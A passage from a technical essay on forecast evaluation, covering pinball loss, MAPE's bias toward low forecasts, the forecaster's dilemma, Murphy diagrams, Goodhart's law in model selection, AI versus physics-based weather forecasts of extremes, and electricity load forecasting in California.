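Pinball loss matches these costs. At level τ, the penalty is τ for each unit of under-forecast and 1 − τ for each unit of over-forecast. If τ = r/(1 + r), the two penalties are in the ratio r to 1, so pinball loss ranks forecasts in exactly the same order as their costs. Gneiting traces the link between this score and quantiles to Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961, eight years before Granger's paper.

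Suppose demand for an item follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Each unit short costs 9 and each unit over costs 1, so the forecast with the lowest expected cost is the 90% quantile, 125.6.

| Forecast | Average shortfall | Average excess | Mean absolute error | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 | 79.8 |
| 125.6 | 0.9 | 26.6 | 27.5 | 35.1 |

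The forecast of 100 has a much lower mean absolute error, but it costs more than twice as much. The two forecasts would cost the same if r were about 2.6.

A rough estimate of r is often good enough. If r is actually 9, someone who thought it was 4 would forecast 116.8 and have an expected cost of 39.2, while someone who thought it was 19 would forecast 132.9 and have an expected cost of 37.1. Both costs are much closer to the minimum of 35.1 than to the 79.8 that results from ignoring the difference in costs.

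The choice of which number to report can also hide how good a model is. Suppose a more precise model cuts the standard deviation to 10 but reports the mean. Its mean absolute error is only 8.0, but its expected cost is 39.9, more than the 35.1 of the less precise model, which reports its 90% quantile. If the more precise model also reported its 90% quantile, its expected cost would fall to 17.5. An evaluator who compares costs without using the same quantile for both models could reject the more precise one.

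Granger suggested adding a constant to an ordinary forecast, and called this useful but suboptimal. The constant in the example, 25.6, is right only while the uncertainty stays the same. A day with a standard deviation of 40 needs an addition of 51.3.

Forecasts that are wrong in one direction on average may therefore suit their users well. Iacopini, Ravazzolo and Rossini (2020), in *Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting*, cite evidence that professional forecasters tend to overestimate economic growth. Other researchers take this as a sign that policymakers fear under-prediction more than over-prediction. The bias alone doesn't prove that, since forecasters may simply be mistaken, but squared error would penalize the bias in either case.

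### Percentage error favours low forecasts

Businesses often use the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which averages

|forecast − actual value| ÷ actual value

Between 44% and 52% of respondents used absolute percentage error in three business surveys published between 1995 and 2007 and cited by Gneiting, more than used absolute or squared error. It is easy to explain and lets forecasters compare errors between cheap and expensive products.

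MAPE favours low forecasts. When the quantity is positive, a positive forecast that is too low can't be wrong by more than 100%, but the percentage error of a forecast that is too high has no limit. Suppose sales will be either 50 or 150, with equal probability. A forecast of 50 has an expected percentage error of 33%, a forecast of 100 has 67%, and a forecast of 150 has 100%. Gneiting says that MAPE "tends to support severe underforecasts". In the asset simulation, always forecasting 0.0000000001 gives an average error of 100%, far lower than that of any of the three forecasters.

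Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each error by the actual price, so for a given forecast it penalises an over-forecast more than an under-forecast of the same size. If the forecast for a phone is 1,000 złoty, the error is 25% when the phone sells for 800 and 17% when it sells for 1,200. The penalties are equal when the sale price is fixed instead. If the phone sells for 1,000 złoty, forecasts of 800 and 1,200 both have an error of 20%. *Deep Learning vs. Statistical Models for Multi-Horizon Price Forecasting of Second-Hand Electronics* (Buczyński, Woźniak and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven models of Polish resale prices, using MAPE as the main criterion. It wrongly states that MAPE penalises under-forecasting more than over-forecasting, although its own formula divides by the actual price.

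The claim does fit another score in the same study, symmetric MAPE, which divides the error by the average of the forecast and the actual price. For the phone that sells for 1,000 złoty, the forecast of 800 has an error of 22% and the forecast of 1,200 has an error of 18%.

The direction of a forecast error matters here because the prices are for a subscription business, which loses money if its devices lose value faster than forecast. MAPE's bias toward low forecasts happens to suit such a firm, but the size of the bias depends on how uncertain prices are, not on the firm's costs. The bias is probably small here. If prices follow a lognormal distribution with a spread of about 10%, the forecast with the best expected MAPE is about 1% below the median; with a spread of 50%, it would be 22% below. The study's best model had an average error of 8.5% a year ahead, against 14.9% for the best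 statistical baseline, so the bias is unlikely to have decided the ranking.

### Costs that jump or grow faster than the error

Pinball loss represents costs that are proportional to the error. Suppose that in the earlier example a shortfall of more than 20 units also stops a production line, at a fixed cost of 1,000. The cheapest forecast rises from 125.6 to 133.7, which is the 95.4% quantile. If the standard deviation were 10 instead of 20, the cheapest forecast would be the 91.4% quantile. No single pinball loss fits both cases, because the best quantile now depends on how uncertain the need is.

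Costs can also grow with the square of the error. If they do, and a shortfall costs nine times as much as an excess of the same size, the forecast with the lowest expected cost in the example is 117.2. This is lower than the 125.6 for linear costs because squaring also makes large excesses expensive. Statisticians call this forecast an expectile, and a squared error that weights shortfalls and excesses differently is a consistent score for it.

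Sometimes a forecast only has to be close enough. Gneiting cites a proposal to count a prediction of a patient's remaining lifetime as right if it is within a factor of two. A forecast of two months would be right if the patient died after one to four months. The best forecast under this rule is the one whose range is most likely to contain the outcome, and this forecast may be neither the mean nor the median.

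A forecaster who supplies a whole probability distribution can serve users with any of these costs, since each user can calculate the expected cost of every possible action. Granger (1999), in *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions*, argued that users generally need the whole distribution, because the mean is the best forecast only in a very limited set of situations. If the costs are known, the evaluator can score each user's decision directly by its cost.

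Some features of a distribution have no consistent score. Gneiting proved this for conditional value-at-risk, a popular measure of financial risk that gives the average loss in, say, the worst 5% of cases. No score based only on a forecast of this number and the actual loss will always favour the correct forecast.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring forecasts only on the few extreme cases that cause most of the cost makes even good forecasts look too low, and gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a supermarket that checks its sales forecasts only when the strawberries have sold out by midday.

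*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated the problem with a simulation. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part and a random part, and the random part has twice the variance. The perfect forecaster reports the predictable part, the extremist reports it plus 2.5, and a third forecaster always reports zero. The researchers scored the forecasts on all cases and then only on outcomes above 1.64, the highest 5%. They also gave each forecaster a probability distribution centred on the forecast and scored it with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which the table includes.

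| Forecaster | Absolute error, all cases | Absolute error, top 5% | CRPS, top 5% | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Always zero | 0.80 | 2.04 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist, who adds 2.5 to every forecast, has by far the worst absolute error over all cases but the best in the 5% of cases with the highest outcomes. Most of those outcomes occurred when the random part was unusually high, which nobody could have foreseen but which the added 2.5 compensates for. If the random part is small enough, the perfect forecaster has the lowest error even on the extreme cases.

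In the earlier example with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, a forecaster judged by squared error only on the highest 5% of days should forecast 141.3 every day. That is the average need on those days, and the forecast would be the same however rare those days were. The score would leave out the excess stock on the other 95% of days.

Public criticism of forecasters often has the same bias, because it tends to follow disasters. Lerch and colleagues give the example of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. An Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter in 2012 over the failure to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

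Giving extreme outcomes extra weight, instead of dropping the rest, doesn't solve the problem. If an evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, the forecaster gets the best expected score by multiplying the true probabilities by the same weight and rescaling them, which overstates the chance of extreme outcomes. Evaluators can safely select cases by the forecast, however. For example, they can take all the days with a forecast above 130 and check whether the outcomes were as high as forecast.

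### Threshold-weighted scores

A better solution is to weight thresholds. For any threshold z, a forecast distribution gives a probability that the outcome will be no higher than z, and the Brier score compares this probability with what happened. The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over all thresholds. The threshold-weighted CRPS adds them up only over the thresholds of interest, such as those above 1.64 in the simulation.

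This score counts every case, including those without an extreme outcome, so exaggeration makes it worse whenever no extreme follows. It remains proper because the weights don't depend on the outcome. In the last column of the table, the perfect forecaster ranks first again and the extremist ranks last. Loveday and Hertneky (2025) chose this score for that reason in *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts*, which compares an AI weather model with a physics-based one on heavy rain.

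The score hardly separates the perfect forecaster, who gets 0.018, from the one who always predicts zero, who gets 0.019. Lerch and colleagues also found that statistical tests using weighted scores were generally no better at identifying the better forecast than tests using ordinary scores. The reason to use a weighted score is that errors in the range it emphasizes matter more to the user, but it may not show more clearly which forecast is better.

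The threshold-weighted CRPS also has no setting for r. Iacopini and colleagues point out that it treats forecasts that are too high and too low alike. They propose a proper score with an extra parameter that penalises errors in one direction more than the other. A user whose misses are expensive would need that score or a direct calculation of cost.

### Record-breaking weather

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with HRES, the high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and found that HRES did better on record-breaking events. The data for 2020 alone included 162,751 heat records, according to Physics World. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), one of the researchers called physics-based models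 "indispensable" for the most extreme events.

The study measured the size of errors on records that had occurred, which is where the forecaster's dilemma arises. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the score explained the result. The lead author of the earlier study also worked on this one. It scored the same 2022 forecasts for land areas, from HRES and three AI models, in several ways. HRES generally did best on squared error over observed records only. On a threshold-weighted squared error over all cases, HRES did considerably worse than every AI model at longer lead times.

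HRES forecasts records more often than the AI models, so it misses fewer but raises more false alarms. The rates Biegert and colleagues published for heat imply the following counts for every 100 records that occurred. The last two columns apply the cost ratio for yes-or-no predictions.

| Model | Misses | False alarms | Cost at r = 1 | Cost at r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47 | 99 | 146 | 568 |
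| GraphCast (AI) | 70 | 30 | 100 | 729 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 82 | 18 | 100 | 834 |
| Aurora (AI) | 73 | 11 | 84 | 743 |

HRES and Aurora tie when a miss costs about 3.3 times as much as a false alarm. HRES has the lowest cost of the four models above that ratio, and Aurora has the lowest below it. The same calculation gives a break-even ratio of about 2 for both cold and wind records.

Neither squared-error score comes close to such a ratio. Scoring only observed records leaves out false alarms, while the threshold-weighted squared error penalizes them too heavily for most users. If the threshold is t, forecasting t − d when the outcome is t + d adds d² to the score, while forecasting t + d when the outcome is t − d adds 3d². A false alarm therefore counts three times as much as an equally large miss. Biegert and colleagues warn that the score may not suit people for whom missing a dangerous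 event is worse than a false alarm.

Much of the difference between the models can be corrected after the forecast. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) proposes converting each model's single-value forecasts into probabilities, fitted to observed outcomes, before scoring them. When Biegert and colleagues did this, HRES no longer had a consistent lead. They concluded that all the models' forecasts contained roughly the same information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather's were the least informative. A user of Aurora who is worried about heat could therefore issue warnings when its forecast is somewhat below the record, accepting more false alarms in order to miss fewer extremes.

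Wessel and colleagues found that AI models were better at forecasting record heat when both sides gave probabilities, and they argue that the single-value comparison was unfair. AI models trained on squared error learn to predict something close to the mean of the possible outcomes, which is rarely a record. HRES is a single simulation of how the weather might develop, so it can reach extremes that an average smooths out.

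Their own study also shows why counting misses isn't enough. Between 39% and 45% of observed heat records were hotter than every simulation in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for Google's AI model, WeatherNext2. A simple statistical correction lowered the ensemble's figure to between 9% and 16%, so the corrected ensemble did as well as WeatherNext2 by this measure. But it predicted records too often, and WeatherNext2 still beat it on the Brier score and the threshold-weighted CRPS.

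The results also depend on which data count as the truth. Wessel and colleagues used two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022, one with 622,799 heat records and the other with 795,818. Only 317,268 records appeared in both. The AI models had a clear advantage when scored against ECMWF's operational data, but an inconsistent one when scored against the older ERA5 reconstruction. They also did better when scored against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, which supports the main result for heat.

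The evidence on wind is more favourable to HRES. *Beyond the record* (2026) re-examined single-value forecasts for 2020 and found that the most accurate model for heat and cold records depended on the reference data. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors regardless of the reference data. That comparison again covered only records that had occurred, and HRES's lead was less consistent when the researchers scored whether the models had forecast a record at all.

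## When a different score picks a different model

A score that misstates the user's costs does harm only if it changes which model the user picks. A score is consistent if someone gets the best result on average by reporting the requested feature. Under certain conditions, all consistent scores rank the candidates in the same order, so using one that misstates the costs can't change the user's choice.

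### When all consistent scores agree

Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, gives three conditions under which scores agree on which forecaster is better. One forecaster must have all the other's information plus something useful. Both must use correctly specified models, meaning the models can reproduce the true mean given what each forecaster knows. Neither model may have estimation error, which parameters estimated from a limited sample always have. If all three conditions hold, the better-informed forecaster has the lower expected score on squared error and every other score consistent for the mean. The same holds for forecasts of quantiles and whole distributions.

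The better-informed forecaster could always ignore the extra information and copy the other forecast. Because the score is consistent, using the extra information can't do worse, on average, than copying. Holzmann and Eulert proved a general version of this in *The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014).

A score that rewards misreporting can favor a different forecaster than CRPS and log loss do. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) simulates three forecasters, each with more information than the last, who make ideal use of what they have. Their CRPS (lower is better) improves from 1.37 to 0.95 to 0.50 as information increases, and log loss ranks them in the same order. But a linear score that is not proper favors a pessimist who has the same information as the best forecaster and reports the wrong probabilities.

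### How the agreement breaks

Patton shows that breaking any one of the conditions can make the ranking depend on the score. Two of the demonstrations use a series in which each value depends on the previous five. In both, Patton scores the forecasts with a family of scores that are all consistent for the mean. The parameter a sets the shape of the score. Setting a = 0 gives squared error, positive values give more weight to decisions at the high end of the range, and negative values give more weight to the low end.

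Patton first compares two misspecified models, one that repeats the last value and one that averages the last two. Repeating the last value scores better when a is near 0, and averaging scores better further from 0. To show the effect of estimation error, Patton then fits a model with two past values and a model with the correct five, using only 36 observations at a time. The correct model scores better near a = 0, but the simpler one scores better once a is more than about 0.4 from 0 in either direction, because estimating fewer parameters introduces less error.

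Different information has the same effect, even if both forecasters use theirs perfectly. In Patton's example, two shocks affect the outcome. A small one raises or lowers it by 1 with equal probability, and a crisis, which has a 5% chance, lowers it by 5. One forecaster sees only the small shock and the other sees only the crisis. If the outcome is the value of an asset that is worth 10 on average when there is no crisis, the first forecasts 10.75 or 8.75, and the second forecasts 5 in a crisis and 10 otherwise.

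Suppose a buyer is offered the asset at a fixed price and buys it whenever the forecast is above that price. The average profit is as follows.

| Price | Profit using the small-shock forecast | Profit using the crisis forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.75 | 1.90 |
| 9 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 9.50 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| 10.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The forecasts tie at a price of about 9.17. At lower prices, avoiding a crash matters most. At 10.25, the crisis forecast never exceeds the price, so its user never buys and misses the good days. The crisis forecast has a slightly lower squared error, 2.00 against 2.19, but it is the wrong choice for anyone facing a price between 9.17 and 10.75.

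These complications are normal in practice. Patton compared one-year forecasts of US inflation from 1982 to 2016. On squared error, Federal Reserve staff forecasts beat the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which beat the University of Michigan's consumer survey. Both rankings reversed under other scores that are consistent for the mean, although none of the differences was statistically significant. One pair of individual professionals swapped ranks depending on whether the score penalized overestimates or underestimates more, while another pair kept the same order on every score Patton tried.

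Patton concludes that whoever commissions forecasts should announce the exact score, not just ask for "the mean". Gneiting had accepted either approach. But the three conditions are sufficient, not necessary. Krüger and Ziegel (2018), in *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance*, describe cases in which one forecast is better on every consistent score even though the forecasters have different information and imperfect models.

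### Murphy diagrams

There are infinitely many consistent scores for the mean, so nobody can check them one at a time. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, found a way round this. They proved that each of these scores is a weighted average of elementary scores, and that each elementary score corresponds to one simple decision. For a forecast of the mean, the decision is the buyer's choice above. At a price θ,

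elementary score = |outcome − θ| if θ lies between the forecast and the outcome, and 0 otherwise

up to a constant factor. This is the buyer's regret, the profit lost compared with someone who knew the outcome. Squared error gives every price equal weight.

A Murphy diagram plots each forecast's average elementary score against θ. Ehm and colleagues named it after Murphy, who had drawn similar diagrams in 1977. If one forecast's curve is never above the other's, that forecast is at least as good on every consistent score, so no choice among those scores would favor the other forecast. If the curves cross, the better forecast depends on the decision, and it changes at the value of θ where they cross. In the asset example, that value is a price of 9.17.

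For yes-or-no events, θ is the threshold c = 1/(1 + r), and the elementary score charges c for a false alarm and 1 − c for a miss. Models A and B from the worked example then have straight lines as curves:

A: 60 × (1 − c) + 20 × c = 60 − 40c

B: 10 × (1 − c) + 300 × c = 10 + 290c

The lines cross at c = 0.15, which corresponds to the tie at r = 5.6. Model A has the lower cost over the 85% of the axis above that point, so a score that weights the axis evenly will rank A first, however high the user's own r is.

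A crossing matters only if it occurs at error costs that users might have. The gap between the curves shows how much worse the wrong choice is, so a crossing matters little when the curves are nearly identical.

Ehm and colleagues found both patterns in real forecasts. In 186 quarters of US recession forecasts, the professional forecasters' curve was below that of a statistical model at every threshold, though the difference was statistically clear only at low thresholds. For inflation, the curves of the professionals and the consumers in the Michigan survey crossed. Ehm and colleagues also compared ten artificial forecasters who gave probabilities for 21 events. One forecaster was at least as good as the other at every threshold in only 3 of the 45 pairs. Crossings are likely with so few events because one or two outcomes can move a curve.

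Crossings seem to be common in larger datasets too. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) proves that the Murphy curves of two calibrated predictors cross exactly as often as their Lorenz curves, which show how unevenly the predictions are spread over cases. According to the same paper, Lorenz curves that don't cross are very rare in practice. For yes-or-no events, the ROC curves of two calibrated forecasts also cross as many times as their Murphy curves, according to *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026). So if one calibrated model's ROC curve is above the other's throughout, that model is better at any cost ratio.

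A Murphy diagram compares forecasts only on scores that suit the feature being forecast, such as the mean or a quantile. In the earlier stock example, the forecast of 100 beats the forecast of 125.6 on every score that is consistent for the mean, even though stocking 125.6 leads to lower costs. A user with those costs needs both models to report the 90% quantile, and a Murphy diagram for that quantile.

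### Choosing the best of many candidates

Teams often compare dozens or hundreds of candidate models, which makes choosing one a form of optimisation. They pick the model with the highest score and hope it also does well on what they care about, such as a low cost in use.

Suppose that score and true value are jointly normal across candidates, with correlation ρ, and measure both in standard deviations from the average candidate. The true value then equals ρ times the score plus a remainder that averages zero and is unrelated to the score. Picking the highest score reveals nothing about the remainder, so

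expected true value of the winner = ρ × expected highest score among N candidates

| Candidates (N) | Choosing on true value | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 | 0.46 | −0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 0.97 | −0.97 |

With 100 candidates and a correlation of 0.3, the team gets a model 0.75 standard deviations better than average, whereas choosing on true value would have given 2.51. The score still helps, since a random pick would give 0 on average. But improving the score can help about as much as testing many more candidates. Doubling the correlation to 0.6 with 10 candidates gives almost as large a gain as testing 1,000 at 0.3.

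If the correlation is negative, the winner is worse than a random pick, and testing more candidates makes the expected result worse still.

Only errors that differ between candidates can lower the correlation. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) forecasts the performance of 19 language models to choose among them, and splits each forecast error into a part shared by all the models and a part specific to one. The shared part can't change how the models rank. In the monthly forecasts, one method had a much lower average error than another mainly because its shared error was smaller, which didn't help in choosing a model.

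### Leaving out one type of error

Random noise in a score pulls ρ toward zero but doesn't make it negative. Leaving out a type of error can make ρ negative, because raising a model's threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

Suppose a score counts only false alarms. Let M be a model's misses and F its false alarms, so that the user's cost is r × M + F. Suppose also that M and F vary equally from one candidate to the next and have a correlation of −k. The correlation between having a good score and having a low cost is then

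ρ = (1 − r × k) ÷ √(1 + r² − 2 × r × k)

which is negative whenever r × k is above 1.

When r = 10 and misses and false alarms are unrelated (k = 0), ρ is 0.10. The omitted misses act like noise, and the best-scoring of 100 candidates is still 0.25 standard deviations better than average. At the same r, if k = 0.5, ρ is −0.42 and the best-scoring candidate is 1.05 standard deviations worse than average. With 1,000 candidates, it would be 1.36 standard deviations worse.

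If the candidates differ mainly in skill, the better ones make fewer errors of both types, and the incomplete score is a fairly good guide. With a correlation of +0.5 between misses and false alarms, for example, ρ rises to 0.57. The risk of choosing the wrong model is greatest when the candidates are about equally skilful and differ mainly in how readily they raise an alarm.

Accuracy counts both types of error, but it can have the same problem when events are rare, because false alarms may vary far more than misses. If false alarms vary five times as much, with k = 0.5 and r = 50, the correlation between accuracy and low cost is −0.24.

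Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Service*, found in real data that forecasting methods that ranked higher on accuracy tended to rank lower on filled orders. They compared 38 methods for a company that supplies spare parts and pays penalties for shortfalls. The typical part had no demand in 70% of months. The researchers fed each method's forecasts into the same stocking rule and replayed 20,330 orders, counting an order as filled only if every part in it was available. The correlation between the methods' ranks on accuracy and on filled orders was −0.56 (95% confidence interval −0.78 to −0.26).

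The direction of the errors explains much of this. The accuracy score penalises forecasts equally for being too high or too low. But a forecast that is too high leaves spare stock on the shelf, while one that is too low can ruin a whole order. Classical methods designed for sparse demand tended to over-forecast in periods without demand, and ranked near the bottom on accuracy.

The share of filled orders is also an incomplete score. It leaves out the cost of extra stock, so choosing on it alone would favor methods that overstock. *Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs* (2026) measured total inventory cost in simulated spare-parts stores. The most accurate methods did not always cost the least, and the less accurate classical methods were sometimes much cheaper. However, the negative correlation may be specific to sparse demand. Chin and colleagues cite an earlier study of smoother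 retail sales that found a weak positive link between forecast accuracy and inventory results.

### Goodhart's law when nobody games the score

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. People now apply this observation, known as Goodhart's law, to almost any target that goes wrong. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms, only one of which needs a second party with different aims.

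The table of candidates shows regressional Goodhart. The highest score reflects partly skill and partly whatever else affects the score, so the winner's true value is usually less impressive than its score. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no imperfect measure can avoid this. In their simple model, the score is the true value plus independent noise, so choosing the candidate with the highest score is still the best policy.

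Extremal Goodhart occurs when the link between score and value holds for ordinary candidates but fails at the extremes. Among typical alarm systems, those with fewer false alarms may well be better. But a system that never sounds has no false alarms, so a wide enough search for the fewest false alarms will end with a model that never detects anything. Like regressional Goodhart, extremal Goodhart can arise just from selecting models by their scores.

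Causal Goodhart occurs only when someone intervenes to change a score in a way that doesn't serve the goal. Suppose a team notices that its most accurate models raise few alarms, so it raises the alarm threshold on all its models. Accuracy may rise while the harm from misses rises faster. Even a well-meaning team can cause this by repeatedly testing and adjusting its models, but not by only choosing among finished ones.

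In adversarial Goodhart, another party exploits the score for their own purposes, as when the supplier switches off the alarms to earn a bonus. Keeping the score secret might stop that supplier, but it wouldn't prevent the first two mechanisms, which occur even when everyone is honest.

### How often rankings change

Reversal rates are easier to interpret when compared with the rate expected if score and true value are jointly normal with correlation ρ. In that case, the score ranks two randomly chosen candidates in the wrong order with probability arccos(ρ)/π. This is 50% when the score is unrelated to true value (ρ = 0), 40% when ρ = 0.3 and 14% when ρ = 0.9.

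*ActTime* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods in four simulated systems: battery control in buildings, traffic signals, greenhouses and inventory. It tested how well each method predicted what happened, how well it predicted the effects of different actions, and how well it ranked possible plans. Between the first and second tests, 17.8% of pairs of methods changed order, and between the second and third, 28.4% did, ranging from 17.3% for traffic to 41.3% for buildings.

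The study's main results allow a direct comparison of forecast accuracy with the cost of decisions, which neither figure provides. Across the four systems, average forecast error and regret rank 21 of 112 pairs of methods, or 19%, in opposite orders. In the normal model, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.83 between the two scores. The most accurate method also had the lowest regret in three of the systems. In the fourth, inventory, a simple linear regression had nearly three times the forecast error of the most accurate method but about 25% less regret.

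*From Forecasting Leaderboards to Deployment Decisions* (Kim, 2026) reports a higher figure. In 155 of the 362 combinations of real data and decision settings that Kim checked (43%), the best forecaster was not the best model for the decision. Kim warns against treating this as an estimate of how common the problem is, and none of the 155 cases passed every test in the study.

Kim's tests, however, covered only reversals caused by the cost of switching between actions, which is a narrower problem than metric misspecification. Kim therefore excluded 96 cases in which the winners already differed without that cost. Those cases could be examples of the mismatch between score and costs discussed here, but Kim didn't check them for ties or chance. Of the other 59, two were too close to call, 32 had too much statistical uncertainty and 25 did not recur often enough. A count of different winners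 therefore includes both real reversals and differences due to chance.

Kim confirmed one clear reversal, in a system that chooses which traffic alerts to issue. Without a penalty for switching alerts, the most reactive forecaster was best on both measures. With the penalty, a smoother forecaster led to better decisions in all 100 repetitions, because the reactive one led to frequent switches.

Two models with almost the same score can lead to decisions with different costs. In *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, Raeth and Ludwig (2025) compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with ArchesWeatherGen, an AI model. The two models had similar CRPS for temperature 15 days ahead. For a farmer deciding whether to protect crops from frost, choosing the AI model lowered costs by up to 15% if the crops died only in severe cold, but raised them by up to 11% if the crops were more sensitive. For wind-power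 producers deciding how much electricity to promise, the choice of model made little difference. Raeth and Ludwig suggest this is because the decision uses the whole range of the forecast and, like ordinary scores, penalises errors similarly across it. They invented the cost functions and scored each model against a different record of the weather, so the percentages are only illustrative.

Other reversals add almost no cost. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested forecasts of food sales with r = 5. The model with the lowest squared error had the second-lowest inventory cost, 3.70 a day against 3.67 for the cheapest, so choosing by squared error added less than 1% to the cost. In *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests language models on predicting and planning changes to a company, the best forecaster also chose the most valuable plans, though the top seven models' plans were too close in value to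 rank reliably. Lower in the ranking, two models forecast about equally well, improving on a simple baseline by 62% and 59%, but the first model's plans were worth at least 5% of the company's costs, while the second's added little value.

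## Electricity grids: the cost of forecasting too little demand

Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment, but large power stations can take hours to start. Grid operators and electricity suppliers therefore use a forecast of demand, which engineers call load, to plan a day ahead. In California, companies submit hourly schedules by 10 a.m. for the following day, and a real-time market then balances supply and demand every five minutes.

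Forecasters usually compare load models by mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), although it favours forecasts that are too low, which usually cost more than forecasts that are too high. *Assessing and Comparing Short Term Load Forecasting Performance* (Koponen, Ikäheimo and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey of 681 household demand forecasts in which MAPE was the most common of 15 error measures.

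### Shortfalls and surpluses

If demand is lower than forecast, the operator has started power stations it did not need, and suppliers may have to sell surplus power at a low price. If demand is higher, somebody has to buy replacement power at short notice. When there isn't enough to buy, the operator cuts off some customers (load shedding). Zhang, Wang and Hug (2021) conclude in *Cost-Oriented Load Forecasting* that the costs of forecast errors are probably neither symmetric nor quadratic, and that the same 3% error can cost different amounts on different days, depending on the state of the grid.

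*Application-Driven Learning* (2021) gives a simple example. Demand will be either 0 or 2 megawatt-hours (MWh), with equal probability. Generating power costs $10 per MWh, and each MWh of unmet demand costs $100. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 1 MWh. An operator who schedules that plus a margin of 0.1 MWh pays $11 if demand is 0 and $101 if it is 2 MWh, or $56 on average. Scheduling 2 MWh would cost $20 in either case.

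Failing to forecast a peak is especially expensive. Koponen and colleagues point out that overloaded cables and transformers lose more energy and wear out faster. According to British figures they cite, cutting demand by 1 MWh saves 0.11 MWh of transmission losses at peak load but only 0.024 MWh at 60% of peak load.

The cost of a forecast error also depends on how the market settles imbalances, the differences between scheduled and actual power. In the Nordic system that Koponen and colleagues describe, suppliers pay for a shortfall and are paid for a surplus at the same price per MWh, and they also pay a fee of €0.50 per MWh. Apart from the fee, a shortfall costs extra only if the balancing price is above the day-ahead price. Some other countries price shortfalls and surpluses separately, which makes errors in load forecasts much more expensive.

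California ran short of power on 14 and 15 August 2020, during a heat wave. CAISO, the state's main grid operator, told suppliers to cut demand because of system-wide conditions for the first time since 2001, according to its *Report on system and market conditions, issues and performance* (2020). The Columbian's *A combination of factors caused California's rolling blackouts in August* reports that utilities and other buyers had scheduled about 3,400 megawatts (MW) too little demand on those days. Another cause was that solar and wind output fell by more than 5,400 MW in the early evening of 14 August, while demand was still high. The under-scheduling does not prove that the buyers' forecasts were wrong, since a buyer can schedule less than it expects to need. CAISO's *Preliminary Root Cause Analysis* (2020) lists some day-ahead market practices among the factors that made the shortage worse.

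### Accuracy and reserves in California

Hong and Lee (2026), in *Reliable Grid Forecasting*, tested whether the models with the lowest MAPE also leave California's grid least exposed to a shortfall. They compared six neural networks on 84,498 hourly records from November 2023 to November 2025 for five areas, including the whole CAISO system. S-Mamba and PowerMamba are state space models, which carry a running summary of past data forward. Mamba-ProbTSF is a version of S-Mamba that predicts a probability distribution. The other three are two transformers, iTransformer and PatchTST, and an LSTM, which is an older type of network.

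In the first experiment, Hong and Lee retrained the models every 90 days and tested them on the days that followed. Adding weather data made the day-ahead forecasts more accurate for every model that had results both with and without it. PowerMamba did best, with a MAPE of 3.68%.

They then fine-tuned four of the weather models in three ways and compared the results on a single test period. The first minimised squared error. The second predicted the 2.5%, 50% and 97.5% quantiles with pinball loss and used the median as the scheduled forecast. The third added a penalty for over-forecasting.

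Besides MAPE, they reported the average bias and two measures of the risk of a shortfall. The under-prediction rate is the share of hours in which demand was above the forecast. The reserve requirement is the extra capacity needed to cover all but the worst shortfalls:

reserve = 99.5th percentile of (demand − forecast) ÷ forecast, with negative values set to zero

This reserve covers demand in 99.5% of all hours, which leaves about 44 hours a year when it falls short. Hong and Lee describe it as enough to cover 99.5% of under-forecasts, but their formula also includes the hours without a shortfall, as zeros.

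| Model | Training | MAPE | Under-prediction rate | Reserve | Average bias (MW) | Forecast plus reserve (MW, estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-Mamba | Squared error | 4.42% | 43.5% | 16.28% | +244 | 27,000 |
| S-Mamba | Quantiles | 3.63% | 34.0% | 13.65% | +405 | 26,600 |
| S-Mamba | Quantiles and bias penalty | 3.86% | 31.2% | 12.75% | +508 | 26,500 |
| PowerMamba | Squared error | 3.95% | 38.4% | 12.91% | +371 | 26,400 |
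| PowerMamba | Quantiles | 4.19% | 34.6% | 13.65% | +480 | 26,700 |
| PowerMamba | Quantiles and bias penalty | 9.01% | 6.2% | 7.42% | +2,027 | 26,900 |
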